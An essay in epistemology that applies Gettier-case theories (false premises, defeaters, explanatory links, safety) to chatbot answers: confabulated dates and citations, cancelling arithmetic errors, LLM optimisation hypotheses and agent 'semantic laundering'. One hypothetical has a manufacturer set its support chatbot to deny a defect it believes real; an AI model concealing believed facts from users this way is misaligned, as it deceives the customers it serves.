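In December 2025 and January 2026, Chacón Sartori tested stronger models on a practical task, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the main model and GPT-5.2 as a check. The models had to make ten small programs run faster by changing how a compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions, handled the programs' loops. In each round, the model received measurements of a program's performance, stated a hypothesis about what was slowing it down, and chose one of twelve changes. Chacón Sartori then recorded whether the program ran faster and whether the measurement named in the hypothesis moved as the model had predicted.

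The changes succeeded 72% of the time, but the hypotheses passed only 41% of the time. The paper does not report how often a successful change came with a failed hypothesis. If both rates cover the same rounds, this happened in between 31% and 59% of them, so at least 43% of the successful changes came with a hypothesis that failed its test.

In one case, the model proposed vectorising jacobi-2d, a program that repeatedly updates each number in a grid from its neighbours. Vectorisation makes the processor handle several numbers with one instruction. The model predicted that this would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch a number from slower memory because its fastest memory does not hold it. The program ran faster, but the cache miss rate stayed between about 22.17% and 22.18%. Chacón Sartori thinks the gain probably came from something the experiment did not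 measure, such as the processor fetching data earlier or carrying out more instructions at once.

He presents this as epistemic luck, comparable to a Gettier case. But he also attributes the high success rate to decades of sound advice about optimising programs in the training data. If that is why the model recommended vectorisation, the recommendation had a good basis and only the explanation was wrong, as with Helen's 144. A programmer who trusted the recommendation because of the model's record could know that vectorisation would help without knowing why. If they trusted it because of the explanation about cache misses, their reason would be false, and they might waste time trying other ways to reduce cache misses.

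The evidence for any gain in this case is weak because the best result was only 1.27% faster, which ordinary variation between runs might explain. The overall rates are uncertain too. In another experiment, which varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, the average success rate of its changes peaked at 33%, far below 72%. A correct hypothesis can also fail the test if its effect is too small to measure, and a hypothesis can pass because the measurement changed for another reason. Chacón Sartori puts the resulting uncertainty at 10 to 15 percentage points.

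The pattern reversed when the models adjusted the training of a small neural network. In that task, 90% of the hypotheses passed but only 60% of the changes helped. In one round, the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its fix made the error on held-out data about 50% worse. Training errors can be measured directly, whereas a processor's measurements give only indirect signs of what is happening inside it. Chacón Sartori suggests that this difference made the training explanations easier to get right, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

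### Accident or false explanation

None of these rates measures how often an answer was right by accident, because none of the studies recorded what produced each answer. Individual solutions can be more informative. Mang and colleagues describe two solutions to a problem in which a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up two units and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started.

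One application takes (x, y) to (−x, −y + 2), and a second takes it back to (x, y). Six applications therefore return the point to its start, so the answer is (−7, −1).

The model trained only on final answers worked backwards, but it counted each of the three movements in an application as a whole application, so it undid two applications instead of six. It still got the right answer because undoing any even number of applications leaves the point where it is, a fact its solution did not use. With five applications, the same mistake would have given (−7, 1) instead of (7, 3). The mistake is harmless only when the number of applications is a multiple of three, so a reader who trusted this solution would be in a Gettier case.

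The model trained on the marking schemes worked out that two applications cancel and correctly concluded that six do too. While checking its answer, it wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in one place. Mang and colleagues class both solutions as false positives, their term for right answers with faulty working. But the slip in the second came after a valid derivation and did not affect the answer. A reader who followed the derivation would know the answer and why it is right.

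Their annotators sorted the faults in right answers into six types, which differ in the same way. The last column is a judgement about what each type implies for the answer.

| Fault | Example | Count | Is the answer accidental? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, when x is 2 | 34 | Usually not |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 | Yes |
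| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and asserting the rule for every n | 21 | Depends on how well the cases support the rule |
| Miracle Step | Writing x = 73 after deriving −827 | 21 | Depends on where the answer came from |
| Unproven assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, which it is | 18 | Depends on the reason for assuming it |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 | Sometimes |

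Numerical coincidence, which accounts for 22 of the 131 faults, is the only type in which the right answer is clearly accidental in every case. In the clearest example, the task is to add the numerator and denominator of a fraction. The correct fraction is 7/22 and a faulty solution finds 9/20, but both sums are 29. The last type in the table includes both errors that cancel, as in Helen's 408, and slips that could never have changed the answer.

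Pham and colleagues' examples vary just as much. In one, a model was asked for the main airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team is based. It correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda, but it relied on the fact that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which was not in the passages it was given. The annotators rightly marked this step as unsupported, because the model had been told to use only the passages. But if the model recalled the fact from reliable training text, its answer was not correct by accident.

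In another example, a model misread a passage about a man who sold a bicycle with defective brakes, then corrected the error in the next step, since the passage never said he knew about the defect. The solution contains an unsupported step, but the correction led to the right answer.

A step about the film director Mario Bava comes closer to luck. The passages did not say where he died. A model inferred that he died in Rome because his film was Italian and the only Polish embassy in the passages was in Rome. Bava did die in Rome. The inference is a shrewd guess about how someone wrote the question, since the passages in this test contain what is needed for every answer. But the film and the embassy are very weak evidence of where Bava died, and the model could have written the same step if he had died in Milan.

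## False premises, defeaters and the missing explanatory link

Tom believes that 17 × 24 is 408 because he accepts the false claim that 17 × 20 is 350. Gettier's Smith likewise reasons from the false belief that Jones will get the job. An obvious repair to the analysis of knowledge is to require that the justification not rest on anything false. Michael Clark proposed this in 1963, the year of Gettier's paper, and Gilbert Harman defended a version of it ten years later. Philosophers call this requirement the "no false lemmas" condition, where a lemma is an intermediate step in an argument.

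Other philosophers have proposed that such a belief falls short of knowledge because the believer has missed some truth, or because there is no explanatory link between the fact and the belief.

### Whether Helen relies on a false premise

Helen fits the condition less easily than Tom, because she reads only the chatbot's answers. She believes that the schoolteacher was born on 3 June because the chatbot gave that date and because fifty-eight of the sixty dates she checked were correct. Both reasons are true. The chatbot has no information about the schoolteacher, but Helen may never have thought about whether it does, just as people who glance at a clock do not usually think about whether it is running.

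Some Gettier cases contain no false premises, if only conscious premises count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Brian Skyrms. Pete knows that Sure-Fire matches have always lit when struck and that he is holding one, so he believes it will light. His match is the first defective one, and friction alone could not light it, but a freak burst of radiation ignites it as he strikes it. All of Pete's evidence is true, but he does not know that the match will light.

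A defender of the condition can reply that tacit assumptions count as premises. Harman held that the driver who sees the one real barn among façades assumes that his belief is unlikely to be false. Azzouni, in *Blur and Knowledge from Falsehood*, objects that this would require the driver to think about his own beliefs, when he is only thinking about a barn. The objection is weaker in Helen's case because her assumption is about the chatbot, not her own mind. But the defender still has to explain how to tell what someone tacitly assumes.

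One test is whether the person would give up the belief on learning that the assumption was false. This test is too broad, because any discovery that would weaken Helen's confidence would then count as revealing a false assumption. The condition would become a ban on defeaters, which is a different theory.

A better test is whether the person's evidence bears on the belief only if the assumption is true. Sixty checks on other people's dates give Helen evidence about the schoolteacher only if the chatbot answered this question the way it answered the others. It did not, just as Pete's match was unlike the ones that had lit before. By this test, Helen relies on a false assumption when she believes the lucky date, the matching reference or the total of 408, so the condition explains why she lacks knowledge in all three cases.

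When a chatbot gives a user one genuine citation among fabricated ones, whether her belief in it rests on a false premise depends on why she trusts it. If she trusts it because the chatbot's references have usually been real, she correctly assumes that the chatbot produced this one in the usual way. If she trusts it because she thinks the whole list is genuine, she relies on a false premise.

### False premises that do no harm

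The condition can also be too strict. Suppose that Smith, who wrongly believes that Jones owns a Ford, is sitting in a Barcelona café with Brown. He has two reasons to believe that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. One is false, but the other is enough for him to know. A false premise therefore matters only if the justification depends on it. Helen relies on the chatbot's record, so she still knows that 12 × 12 is 144 even if she also accepts the faulty working. Tom has only the working, so the condition implies that he does not know.

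Some philosophers argue that a belief can be knowledge even if it depends on a false premise. In an example by Ted Warfield, a speaker counts 52 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts are enough. He missed a latecomer, so there are 53 people, but he still seems to know that he has enough handouts.

The usual reply is that his real premise was that about 52 people were there, which is true. Peter Klein has a case that is harder to explain this way. Klein believes he has an appointment on Monday because he remembers his secretary telling him so on Friday, but the secretary actually told him on Thursday. The secretary was ill earlier in the week and Klein has forgotten being on campus on Thursday, so if he did not believe the conversation took place on Friday, he would not believe it took place at all. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, though, it may be impossible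 to believe that someone told you something on Friday without also believing that they told you. Klein would then also have the true premise that his secretary told him about the appointment.

Klein argues that a false belief is harmless when it is close enough to the truth. Roughly, it must imply a weaker truth that also supports the conclusion and is supported by the same evidence as the false belief. The speaker's count of 52 implies that fewer than 60 people are present, which is true and shows that 100 handouts are enough. The weaker truth cannot be the conclusion itself. Otherwise, Smith's false belief in Gettier's case, "Jones owns a Ford", would count as harmless because it implies his conclusion that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona.

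A chatbot's slip can be harmless in the same way. Suppose Tom has 17 boxes of 24 leaflets and wants to know whether that is enough for 300 visitors. The chatbot correctly gives 17 × 20 as 340, but it gives 17 × 4 as 78 instead of 68 and reaches 418. Tom knows that he has enough leaflets, although he has the number wrong. If the chatbot had made the two errors that cancel, he would know that he had enough but not that he had 408. The false products would imply the truth that the total is over 400, but that truth does not support the exact figure.

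Azzouni instead separates harmless errors from harmful ones by treating a botched method as a method in its own right and asking how reliable it is for the question at hand. Counting an audience while overlooking latecomers is a reliable way to find out whether 100 handouts are enough. Mistakes in carrying leave a sum close to the right answer, whereas a misplaced zero in long multiplication can put it far off. This sorts the cases sensibly, but it judges a method by how often it succeeds, so whether a premise is false no longer matters in itself.

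### Truths that would undermine the belief

On a defeasibility account, a person lacks knowledge if there is a defeater, meaning a truth that would remove their justification if they learned it. "The chatbot composed this reference and has no record of the paper" is a defeater for Helen's belief that Ellis's paper exists. The account does not require her to have assumed anything about the chatbot, so it avoids the difficulty about tacit premises. It also explains the lucky date, Pete's match and the total of 408.

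But some defeaters are misleading. In an example by Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher sees a student he knows well, Grabit, steal a library book. Unknown to the teacher, Grabit's mother has said that her son was thousands of miles away and that his identical twin was in the library. It is true that she said this, and if the teacher learned only that, he would no longer be justified in blaming Grabit. But the mother is delusional and there is no twin, so the teacher surely knows that Grabit stole the book, despite what she said.

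Idle reasoning produces a misleading defeater of the same kind. The chatbot's working for 144 does contain two errors, and if Helen learned only this, she would have reason to doubt the answer. But the errors had no effect on the answer, so if the teacher knows who stole the book, Helen should also count as knowing that 12 × 12 is 144.

Lehrer and Paxson solve this by counting a truth as a defeater only if the believer is completely justified in thinking it false. The teacher has no evidence about what Grabit's mother said, so her remark no longer counts. In Helen's case, the fact that the chatbot's working is wrong still counts, because its good record with calculations arguably justifies her in thinking the working is correct.

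The solution also counts some beliefs as knowledge when they are true only by luck. Suppose a man locks his front door and checks it three times before leaving for work. His wife comes home, unlocks the door and, unusually for her, locks it again when she leaves. The man still believes that the door is locked, but he is right only by luck. He has no evidence about whether his wife came home, so Lehrer and Paxson's definition does not count the unlocking as a defeater. Similarly, a user who had no idea how chatbots work might not be completely justified in believing that this one did not compose its answer, so under this definition her ignorance could help her gain knowledge from a confabulation.

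Another approach is to ask whether further truths would restore the original justification. If the teacher also learned that Grabit's mother was delusional, he could again rely on what he saw. If Helen learned that the model had recalled 144 and would have given that number whatever steps it wrote, she could again rely on its record. With the matching reference, learning that a library catalogue lists the paper would justify her belief again, but by giving her a new reason, because her original reason, that the chatbot had named the paper, would still not justify it.

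This approach gives plausible verdicts, but it needs a way to tell when the original reason was a good one. The teacher's reason is good because the theft caused what the teacher saw, and Helen's is good because reliable training text produced the 144. The defeasibility account therefore seems to depend on the idea that knowledge requires a link between the belief and the fact.

Whether Helen knows that the one genuine paper on the list exists remains disputed. If she learned that the model had invented the other references, she should stop trusting this one too. Those who think she knows will call that discovery a misleading defeater, because it wrongly suggests that the model also invented the genuine reference. Those who think she doesn't know will reply that it correctly shows how risky it was to trust anything on the list.

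### Whether the fact explains the belief

In 1967 Alvin Goldman proposed that a person knows a fact if and only if the fact is causally connected, in an appropriate way, with their believing it. Appropriate connections include perception, memory and chains of causes that the person correctly works out. Darwin's birth led to records and then biographies, which influenced the chatbot's answer through its training data. The schoolteacher's birth had no such effect, and Ellis's paper played no part in causing the model to name it. Goldman limited his theory to empirical facts, so it does not cover multiplication.

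In *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True*, Bogardus and Perrin (2020) replace causation with explanation. On their view, a person knows something if its truth plays a crucial part in explaining why the person believes it. To find the crucial parts, we start with everything that helps explain the belief and remove details until removing any more would make the explanation fail.

A clock that stopped at 8:22 this morning reads 8:22 in the evening because that is when it stopped, not because of the current time. Bogardus and Perrin add that nothing explains the particular result of a truly random process. We can explain why the model gave some date for the schoolteacher, but not why it gave 3 June instead of 9 October, and her actual birthday is not part of the explanation. Zagzebski's recipe fails against this account for the same reason it fails against causal theories.

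A reference that the model composed from an author's habits is a harder test, because Ellis's habits help explain both the paper and the reference. But the paper's existence does not explain why the model named it, so Helen does not know that the paper exists on Bogardus and Perrin's definition. She might know on a looser version they quote from Alan Goldman (not Alvin Goldman), which also allows knowledge if whatever explains the belief ultimately explains the fact.

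Ordinary cases give us reason to want a looser condition. In *Consequences of Explanationism*, Davies (2025) adapts an example from Ernest Sosa in which Smith drops a rubbish bag down the chute in his building. In the lift, he believes that the bag is in the basement, and most people would say that he knows it. But the bag's being there does not explain his belief, because his dropping it explains both. Bogardus and Perrin could say, as they do about some knowledge of the future, that Smith knows only that the bag is in the basement unless something strange has happened, but then people would rarely know where their parked cars are.

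Not every common cause has to satisfy the looser version. Dropping the bag explains why it is in the basement in particular. Ellis's habits explain why Ellis wrote about rural schooling, but not why a paper with exactly this title appeared in 1994. So Helen could know that Ellis probably wrote on the subject without knowing that this paper exists. A society's annual report is more like the bag, because the practice of publishing one every year explains both the reports a reader has seen and the one she has not.

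### Cancelling errors and mathematical truths

Errors that cancel each other out raise a different problem. In an example by Gualtiero Piccinini, A tells B that the rat is on the vat. B mishears this and tells C that the cat is on the mat, but C mishears B and comes to believe that the rat is on the vat. A's knowledge seems to explain C's true belief, although C does not seem to know.

Bogardus and Perrin (2023), in *A Defense of Explanationism against Recent Objections*, reply that the verdict depends on how the mishearing works. If B and C scramble messages at random, the content of A's message makes no difference to what C believes, so C does not know. If they always reverse each other's errors, the result is like a photograph printed from a negative, and C does know. Likewise, if the chatbot's errors were random, its 408 would be a fluke, but if it always made its first product ten too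 high and its second ten too low, it would always get the right total, and Helen could learn from it.

Davies points out that errors can be neither random nor reliably self-correcting. B and C may have been bound to mishear as they did on this occasion, even though their errors would not cancel out on other occasions. Similarly, if a chatbot's software always picks the most likely token, the same question may produce the same two errors every time. The numbers in the question then explain the chatbot's answer and also determine the right one. To explain why the answer is still lucky, we have to add that the same way of calculating would go wrong with other numbers.

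It is also unclear how a mathematical truth could explain anything. Bogardus and Perrin argue that reason lets us see directly that 2 + 2 = 4, and that a sound argument lets us see that its conclusion is true. Davies objects with the example of a man who buys something for $7, sells it for $8, buys it back for $9 and sells it again for $10. Smith works out that the man made $2. Smith knows this, but he believes it because of the prices and his arithmetic, and the profit itself explains nothing. If "seeing" the profit means knowing about it, the seeing does not come before the belief, so it cannot explain the belief. If it means concluding that the profit was $2, we still have to explain how the profit led Smith to that conclusion.

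This objection is convincing, but the account can be adjusted to handle arithmetic. David Faraci, who defends an explanatory view in *Groundwork for an Explanationist Account of Epistemic Coincidence*, gives the example of Eula, who thinks her computer is running a program that produces prime numbers. It is actually generating random numbers, which all happen to be prime. A number's being prime causes nothing, but a program that tested for primes would still produce each number because that number had passed a correct test. Similarly, the model learned that 12 × 12 is 144 from tables compiled by people who multiplied correctly, but no correct calculation led to its answer of 408. In the adjusted account, a correct method connects the belief with the fact, and the mathematical fact itself does not have to explain anything.

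Tom's belief that 12 × 12 is 144 shows that an explanatory link between a fact and a belief may not be enough for knowledge. Suppose the model recalled 144 and then wrote 14 as its second product because adding 14 to 130 gives 144. The correct answer then explains why Tom's addition comes to 144, although both of his premises are false. Davies describes a mother whose son has yellow eyes because he has scurvy. She concludes from his eyes that he is a demon and, since she thinks all demons have scurvy, that he has scurvy. His scurvy explains her belief, but she hardly knows that he has it. Anyone who agrees about the mother should be reluctant to say that Tom knows the answer.

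### The genuine citation and the verdicts

Bogardus and Perrin are unsure whether the explanatory account implies that a driver looking at a real barn among façades knows it is a barn. It might seem to, because the barn explains why he sees one. But as the façades multiply, it becomes more natural to explain his belief by the number of barn-like objects around him. Bogardus and Perrin compare this to explaining a flat tyre after a lorry has spilled nails and screws all over the road. There is no need to mention the particular nail, because so many others could have punctured the tyre. They regard the uncertain verdict as a virtue of the account, since people's intuitions about the case are uncertain too.

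Davies replies that the nail explains the flat tyre, however many other nails were lying nearby. Bogardus and Perrin allow that a belief can be knowledge even if it could easily have been false, so Davies thinks they should accept that the driver knows. The case for knowledge is stronger with the genuine citation. Any reference on the list could have led Helen to believe that there was some paper on the subject, but only this one could have led her to believe that this particular paper existed. The model recalled the reference because the paper exists and other papers cite it.

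The table shows the verdicts on the running examples, counting tacit assumptions as premises and ignoring misleading defeaters. The last column uses the account adjusted for arithmetic.

| Example | No false premises | No defeaters | Explanatory link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lucky date | Does not know | Does not know | Does not know |
| The matching reference | Does not know | Does not know | Does not know |
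| Cancelling errors (408), Helen or Tom | Does not know | Does not know | Does not know |
| Idle reasoning (144), Helen | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Idle reasoning (144), Tom | Does not know | Does not know | Knows, if the model chose its steps to reach 144 |
| Genuine citation among fabricated ones | Knows, unless she relies on the whole list | Disputed | Knows |

### Semantic laundering in agent software

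Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that some software breaks the link between claims and facts by design. They discuss agents, programs that let a language model use tools such as a database search. Many agents treat whatever a tool returns as an observation, but the tool may itself be a language model. If an agent calls a "risk expert" tool to assess a task and the model behind it guesses that the risk is high, the agent's software records the guess as an observation.

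They call it semantic laundering when a claim with little support passes through a trusted interface and is then treated as well supported, although the process has added no new observation or validated rule of inference. They describe it as an "architectural realization" of the Gettier problem.

They also present a theorem, according to which circular justification is inevitable if the software does three things:

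1. It treats the outputs of the agent and the tool as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool's result as an observation.
3. It lets the models' outputs affect whether it asserts a claim.

The paper includes no experiments, on the grounds that the theorem follows from its assumptions. But these assumptions show only that one model's output can affect the standing of another's. Circularity also requires that the second model have no independent information. If one model confabulates a date for Darwin's birth and another recalls the right one, the second can correct the first.

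The comparison with Gettier is also hasty. A Gettier case requires a true belief, but a laundered claim can be false. It may not be justified either, because Romanchuk and Bondar hold that justification comes only from observations and sound rules of inference, and a label in a program is neither. If the claim happens to be true, it may be only a lucky guess. They note that the effect, unlike an ordinary Gettier case, is not accidental. They are right about the labelling, which happens every time, but a mislabelled guess can still be true by accident.

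A Gettier case can arise when a person has good reason to trust the label. Suppose Helen uses an agent whose catalogue search has always returned real records. One day the agent's software sends her request to a second model, which composes the reference to Ellis's paper, and the agent displays it as a search result. Her belief that the paper exists is justified and true, but she does not know it. She falsely assumes that the agent searched a catalogue, the fact that a second model composed the reference is a defeater, and the paper's existence does not explain why the reference appeared.

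Romanchuk and Bondar propose that software should label tools that generate text differently from tools that observe the world or compute from observations, and should never treat generated text as an observation. The label would have warned Helen, though it would not separate recalled answers from confabulated ones. Romanchuk and Bondar go too far in claiming that such labels would rule out the conditions for Gettier cases. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees would be correctly labelled as an observing tool, but someone who trusts it when the room happens to be at 20 degrees is in the same position as the person who consults the stopped clock.

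## Safety: whether the belief could easily have been false

A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have been wrong. Many philosophers think knowledge requires safety, because in Gettier cases it seems the believer could easily have been wrong. The person who relied on the stopped clock, for instance, would have been wrong a minute earlier. Lucky confabulations are harder to explain this way, because the facts they match often could not easily have been different.

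### The condition and its clause on method

Ernest Sosa, who introduced the term in 1999, held that a safe belief is one the person would hold only if it were true. Philosophers usually put this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A world is nearby if little would have to change to bring it about. Bin Zhao (2021), in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, gives a standard version:

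A person's belief that p, formed on basis B, is safe if and only if p is true in every nearby world in which that person believes that p on basis B.

Some writers refer to the method instead of the basis. Either way, the clause is there because of cases like Robert Nozick's example of a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was well, and she would have believed them. She still knows he is well, because she is looking at him. The clause gives this result by excluding the worlds in which she relies on her family's word.

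Pritchard derives the safety condition from an account of luck. An event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of close worlds with the same relevant starting conditions. Closeness is different from probability. A lottery ticket and a bet on Pritchard to win the Olympic 100 metres might have the same odds, but the ticket would win if a few balls fell differently, while much more would have to change for Pritchard to win. This helps to explain why someone can't know from the odds alone that her ticket has lost. She can learn it from a reliable newspaper, even if a misprint is more likely than a win.

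### Truths that could not easily have been false

Simple safety, the version above, gives the wrong verdict on the lucky date, the matching reference and the cancelling errors.

The problem is clearest with arithmetic. Since 17 × 24 is 408 in every possible world, Helen could not believe this and be wrong. Her belief would be safe even if she had chosen the number by tossing coins. The schoolteacher's date of birth and the existence of Ellis's paper are contingent facts, but they are settled before Helen asks about them. The teacher was born decades ago and the paper came out in 1994, so in every nearby world where Helen believes in this date or this paper, she is right.

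A defender of safety could count possible worlds that diverged earlier, but this would misidentify the source of the luck. The birth could easily have come a day later, and Ellis could have abandoned the paper. The model might have produced the same date and reference anyway, so if those worlds count, both beliefs are unsafe. But suppose that doctors had planned the delivery for 3 June and that the journal had commissioned Ellis's paper and would have printed it whatever happened. Both facts would then be much harder to change, yet Helen's beliefs would be just as lucky. Counting worlds that diverged earlier also doesn't help with 408 at all.

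Hirvelä (2019) makes a similar point in *Global Safety* with a case from John Greco. Fred, who is colour-blind, looks at a frog and believes that it is green. All the frogs in his area are bound to be green because of how they evolved, and frogs of other colours could not easily have got there. Fred's belief is safe, but he doesn't know the frog's colour. This is a problem for an early proposal of Pritchard's, which applied safety only to truths that could have been false. That the frog is green is such a truth, because the frog could have been another colour in a distant world.

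In all these cases, the luck is in which proposition the person came to believe. The chatbot could easily have given 9 October, 418, or a title that belongs to no paper, and Helen would have believed it. Simple safety does not cover these possibilities because in each one she would have held a different belief.

Sensitivity, an older condition, handles the reference better. In Nozick's version, as stated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, a person knows that p by a method only if she would not have believed p by that method had p been false. If Ellis had never written the paper, the model would still have composed the reference and Helen would still have believed it, so she does not know. The genuine citation meets the condition, because the model would not have recalled a paper that did not exist. But the condition does not test mathematical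 beliefs, since 17 × 24 could not have been anything but 408. It also rules out too much ordinary knowledge. The man who drops a rubbish bag down the chute would still believe it had reached the basement if it had snagged on the way, so his belief is not sensitive, although he seems to know where the bag is.

### Counting the other answers

Pritchard's solution, called globalised safety, is to count any false belief that the person could easily have formed on the same basis, even if it is a belief in a different proposition. A belief is then safe only if every belief the person forms on that basis in nearby worlds is true.

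A case by E. J. Coffman closely resembles the lucky date. A historian discovers that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1806, not 1809, and writes this in a letter to Sandy. His secretary assumes it is a mistake and changes it to 1809. But the secretary's printer has a fault that replaces every 9 with a random other digit, and it happens to print 1806. Lincoln's year of birth could not easily have been different, so Coffman counts Sandy's belief as safe, although she does not know the year. Grundmann (2020), in *Saving safety from counterexamples*, replies that the printer could just as easily have produced 1807, which Sandy would also have believed. Her belief is therefore unsafe on the globalised condition.

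The same reasoning applies to Helen:

| Helen's belief | Simple safety | What the chatbot could easily have given | Globalised safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher was born on 3 June | Safe | Any of 364 wrong dates | Unsafe |
| Ellis's paper exists | Safe | A title, author or year that matches no paper | Unsafe |
| 17 × 24 is 408 | Safe | 398 or 418, if only one product had been wrong | Unsafe |
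| 12 × 12 is 144, recalled with faulty working | Safe | 144 again | Safe, if only the total counts |

In the last row, whether Helen's belief is safe depends partly on which propositions count. The working for 144 includes the false claim that 12 × 10 is 130. If Helen could easily have read and believed that line, and such a belief counts, her belief in the total is unsafe too.

Zhao discusses a similar case from Sven Bernecker. Mia asks a customer in a football bar about a World Cup match, and he correctly tells her that it was a draw. The fans there are reliable about who won but often wrong about scores, and he could easily have given her a wrong score instead. Mia still seems to know that the match was a draw. Likewise, a model might reliably report that Ellis writes about rural schooling but be unreliable about Ellis's titles. Helen could learn from it what Ellis writes about, even though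 the next line of the answer could easily have misled her.

Timothy Williamson limits the safety condition to propositions close to the one believed, on bases close to the actual one. He does not define closeness, and Hirvelä shows how hard that would be. If a proposition were close to a truth only when it could easily have been true, 12 × 13 = 146 would not be close to 12 × 13 = 156, because it could not have been true at all. A lucky result from a broken calculator would then count as safe again.

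Hirvelä proposes to count only answers to the question that the person is trying to settle, reached by the same competent method. On this view, Helen still knows Darwin's birthday, because the chatbot would not easily have given another answer to "When was Darwin born?" If every date the chatbot could give her counted, the risk of a wrong answer about the schoolteacher would make her belief about Darwin unsafe.

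The proposal also suggests why people disagree about the genuine citation among fabricated ones. In one of Hirvelä's cases, Sofia points at an apple in a bowl where the apples are real and every other fruit is a plastic replica. If she wants to know what is in the bowl, she could easily have gone wrong by pointing at something else. If she wants to know only whether it contains any apples, she could not easily have gone wrong that way, and Hirvelä allows that there is some pressure to say she knows. Similarly, if Helen wants to know what historians have written about harvest and schooling, the invented references are wrong answers that she could easily have believed. If she wants to know only whether this one paper exists, they are not answers to her question. Her knowledge would then depend on what she was curious about, even though her evidence is the same in both cases. This is a little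 odd, but Hirvelä accepts it on the grounds that asking the right question can put a person in a better position to know.

### Zhao's dilemma

Zhao argues that no existing rule about which propositions count gives the right result in both of two cases.

In the first case, taken from José Zalabardo, Roger asks his friend Novak whether the British intelligence service MI6 keeps human brains in vats and feeds them artificial experiences. Novak, who says he works there, is reliable on every other topic, but he wrongly believes that MI6 does keep such brains. To protect the secret, he tells Roger that it doesn't, which is true. As in Zagzebski's recipe, the good luck of Novak's mistake cancels the bad luck of his lie, so Roger doesn't know. Yet Roger's belief passes even globalised safety, because nobody has the technology to keep brains this way and anything else he learned from Novak would have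 been true.

A safety theorist can look for a false belief that Roger could easily have formed. If Roger had asked whether Novak believed his own answer, Novak would have said yes, and Roger would have falsely believed him. If that false belief counts, Roger's actual belief is unsafe.

Zhao's other case, adapted from Jennifer Lackey, blocks this reply. Stella teaches her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She is a creationist and does not believe it, but she prepares her lessons from reliable sources, and the school obliges her to say that she believes what she teaches. Her pupils seem to learn this from her, yet they too could easily have formed a false belief about whether she believed what she told them. Roger's belief is safe unless that sort of belief counts, and if it does count, the pupils do not know that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*.

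Chatbots could produce cases like Roger's. Suppose that a kettle manufacturer misreads a laboratory report and wrongly concludes that its kettles leak lead. It sets its otherwise accurate support chatbot to deny this. A customer asks whether the kettles leak lead, and the chatbot correctly says no, as it would have every time. The kettles could not easily have leaked lead, because none of their parts contains any. The customer's belief is as safe as Roger's and seems just as lucky.

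The dilemma is weaker against the claim that knowledge requires safety than against the claim that safety excludes all luck. Roger and the customer have safe beliefs without knowledge, which is possible if knowledge also requires something else. The comparison with Stella is also questionable. Roger trusts the answer because he thinks Novak believes it, whereas the pupils can rely on the curriculum. Zhao removes this difference by supposing that the pupils' parents have told them to believe Stella because she knows everything she teaches. But the pupils are then relying on a falsehood, and it is less obvious that they know.

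For each of Helen's three unsafe beliefs, the relevant errors are other answers to the question she asked. Any plausible rule about which errors count would include them, so Zhao's dilemma does not change the verdict that these beliefs are unsafe.

### How to describe the method

Grundmann defends one of the broadest versions of safety, which counts every belief the method could easily have produced, whatever its subject. He supports it with the example of Emma, who draws cards from a tombola and believes whatever they say. All the cards about mathematics are true and all the others are false. If Emma draws a card with a sum on it, she doesn't know that the sum is true, but her belief would be safe if only mathematical beliefs counted.

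This version may rule out far too much knowledge when applied to chatbots. Unlike a thermometer, which gives only temperatures, a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject. If Helen's method is believing the chatbot, then its mistakes about village schoolteachers would prevent her from learning Darwin's birthday, the boiling point of water or anything else from it. Grundmann acknowledges a related problem and leaves it open. On this version, someone who sees a cup on a table would not know that the cup is there if another person could easily have left a fake spoon beside it.

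A narrower description of the method would avoid the threat. Grundmann holds that a method can include conditions outside the believer's mind, so reading a working clock and reading a stopped clock are different methods, even if the reader cannot tell them apart. Three factors determine which conditions belong to the method: what normally causes beliefs of this kind, what the person intends to rely on, and what the faculty or instrument is for. On this view, Helen's method for learning Darwin's birthday could be consulting a chatbot that recalls the answer, and its confabulations about other people would not make her belief unsafe.

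Grundmann and Pritchard disagree about a case by Christoph Kelp. A demon wants Chris to believe that the time is 8:22 when he comes downstairs, and will tamper with the clock if necessary. Chris happens to come down at 8:22, so the demon does nothing and Chris reads the right time from a working clock. Grundmann holds that Chris knows the time, because Chris's method is reading a working clock, which makes worlds where the demon stops the clock irrelevant. Pritchard holds that Chris does not know, because Chris could easily have come down at another minute and formed a false belief on the same basis.

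Something similar could happen without a demon. Suppose a provider passes questions to a small backup model whenever its servers are busy. Helen asks for a minor poet's birthday at a quiet moment, and the large model recalls it. Ten minutes later, the small model would have confabulated a date. Pritchard's reasoning implies that she does not know the birthday. Grundmann's view allows that she does, as long as the large model normally answers her questions. Grundmann's result is reasonable, since how often the backup takes over seems relevant, though the boundary will be vague.

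Grundmann excludes the object of the belief from the method, because otherwise the driver who sees the one real barn among façades would be using the safe method of looking at real barns. With the genuine citation, however, it is unclear what counts as the method and what counts as the object. We could treat the chatbot as an instrument that worked properly when it recalled this reference, just as a working clock does. Or we could treat the list as a scene in which Helen happened to look at one item, which would make her position more like the driver's.

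### Reliable models that may not give knowledge

Vandenburgh applies safety to machine learning in general. His main example, the Covid detector mentioned earlier, comes from research by DeGrave and colleagues. A hospital trains a model on chest X-rays from two public collections, one of patients with Covid and one of patients without it. The model performs very well in tests, partly because it has learned to tell the collections apart by clues such as the space above the shoulders.

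The hospital could have found three warning signs. The model does worse on X-rays from elsewhere. Techniques for estimating which parts of an image influenced the result point to areas outside the lungs. And it relies on a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with Covid in the training images but has no causal connection to the disease.

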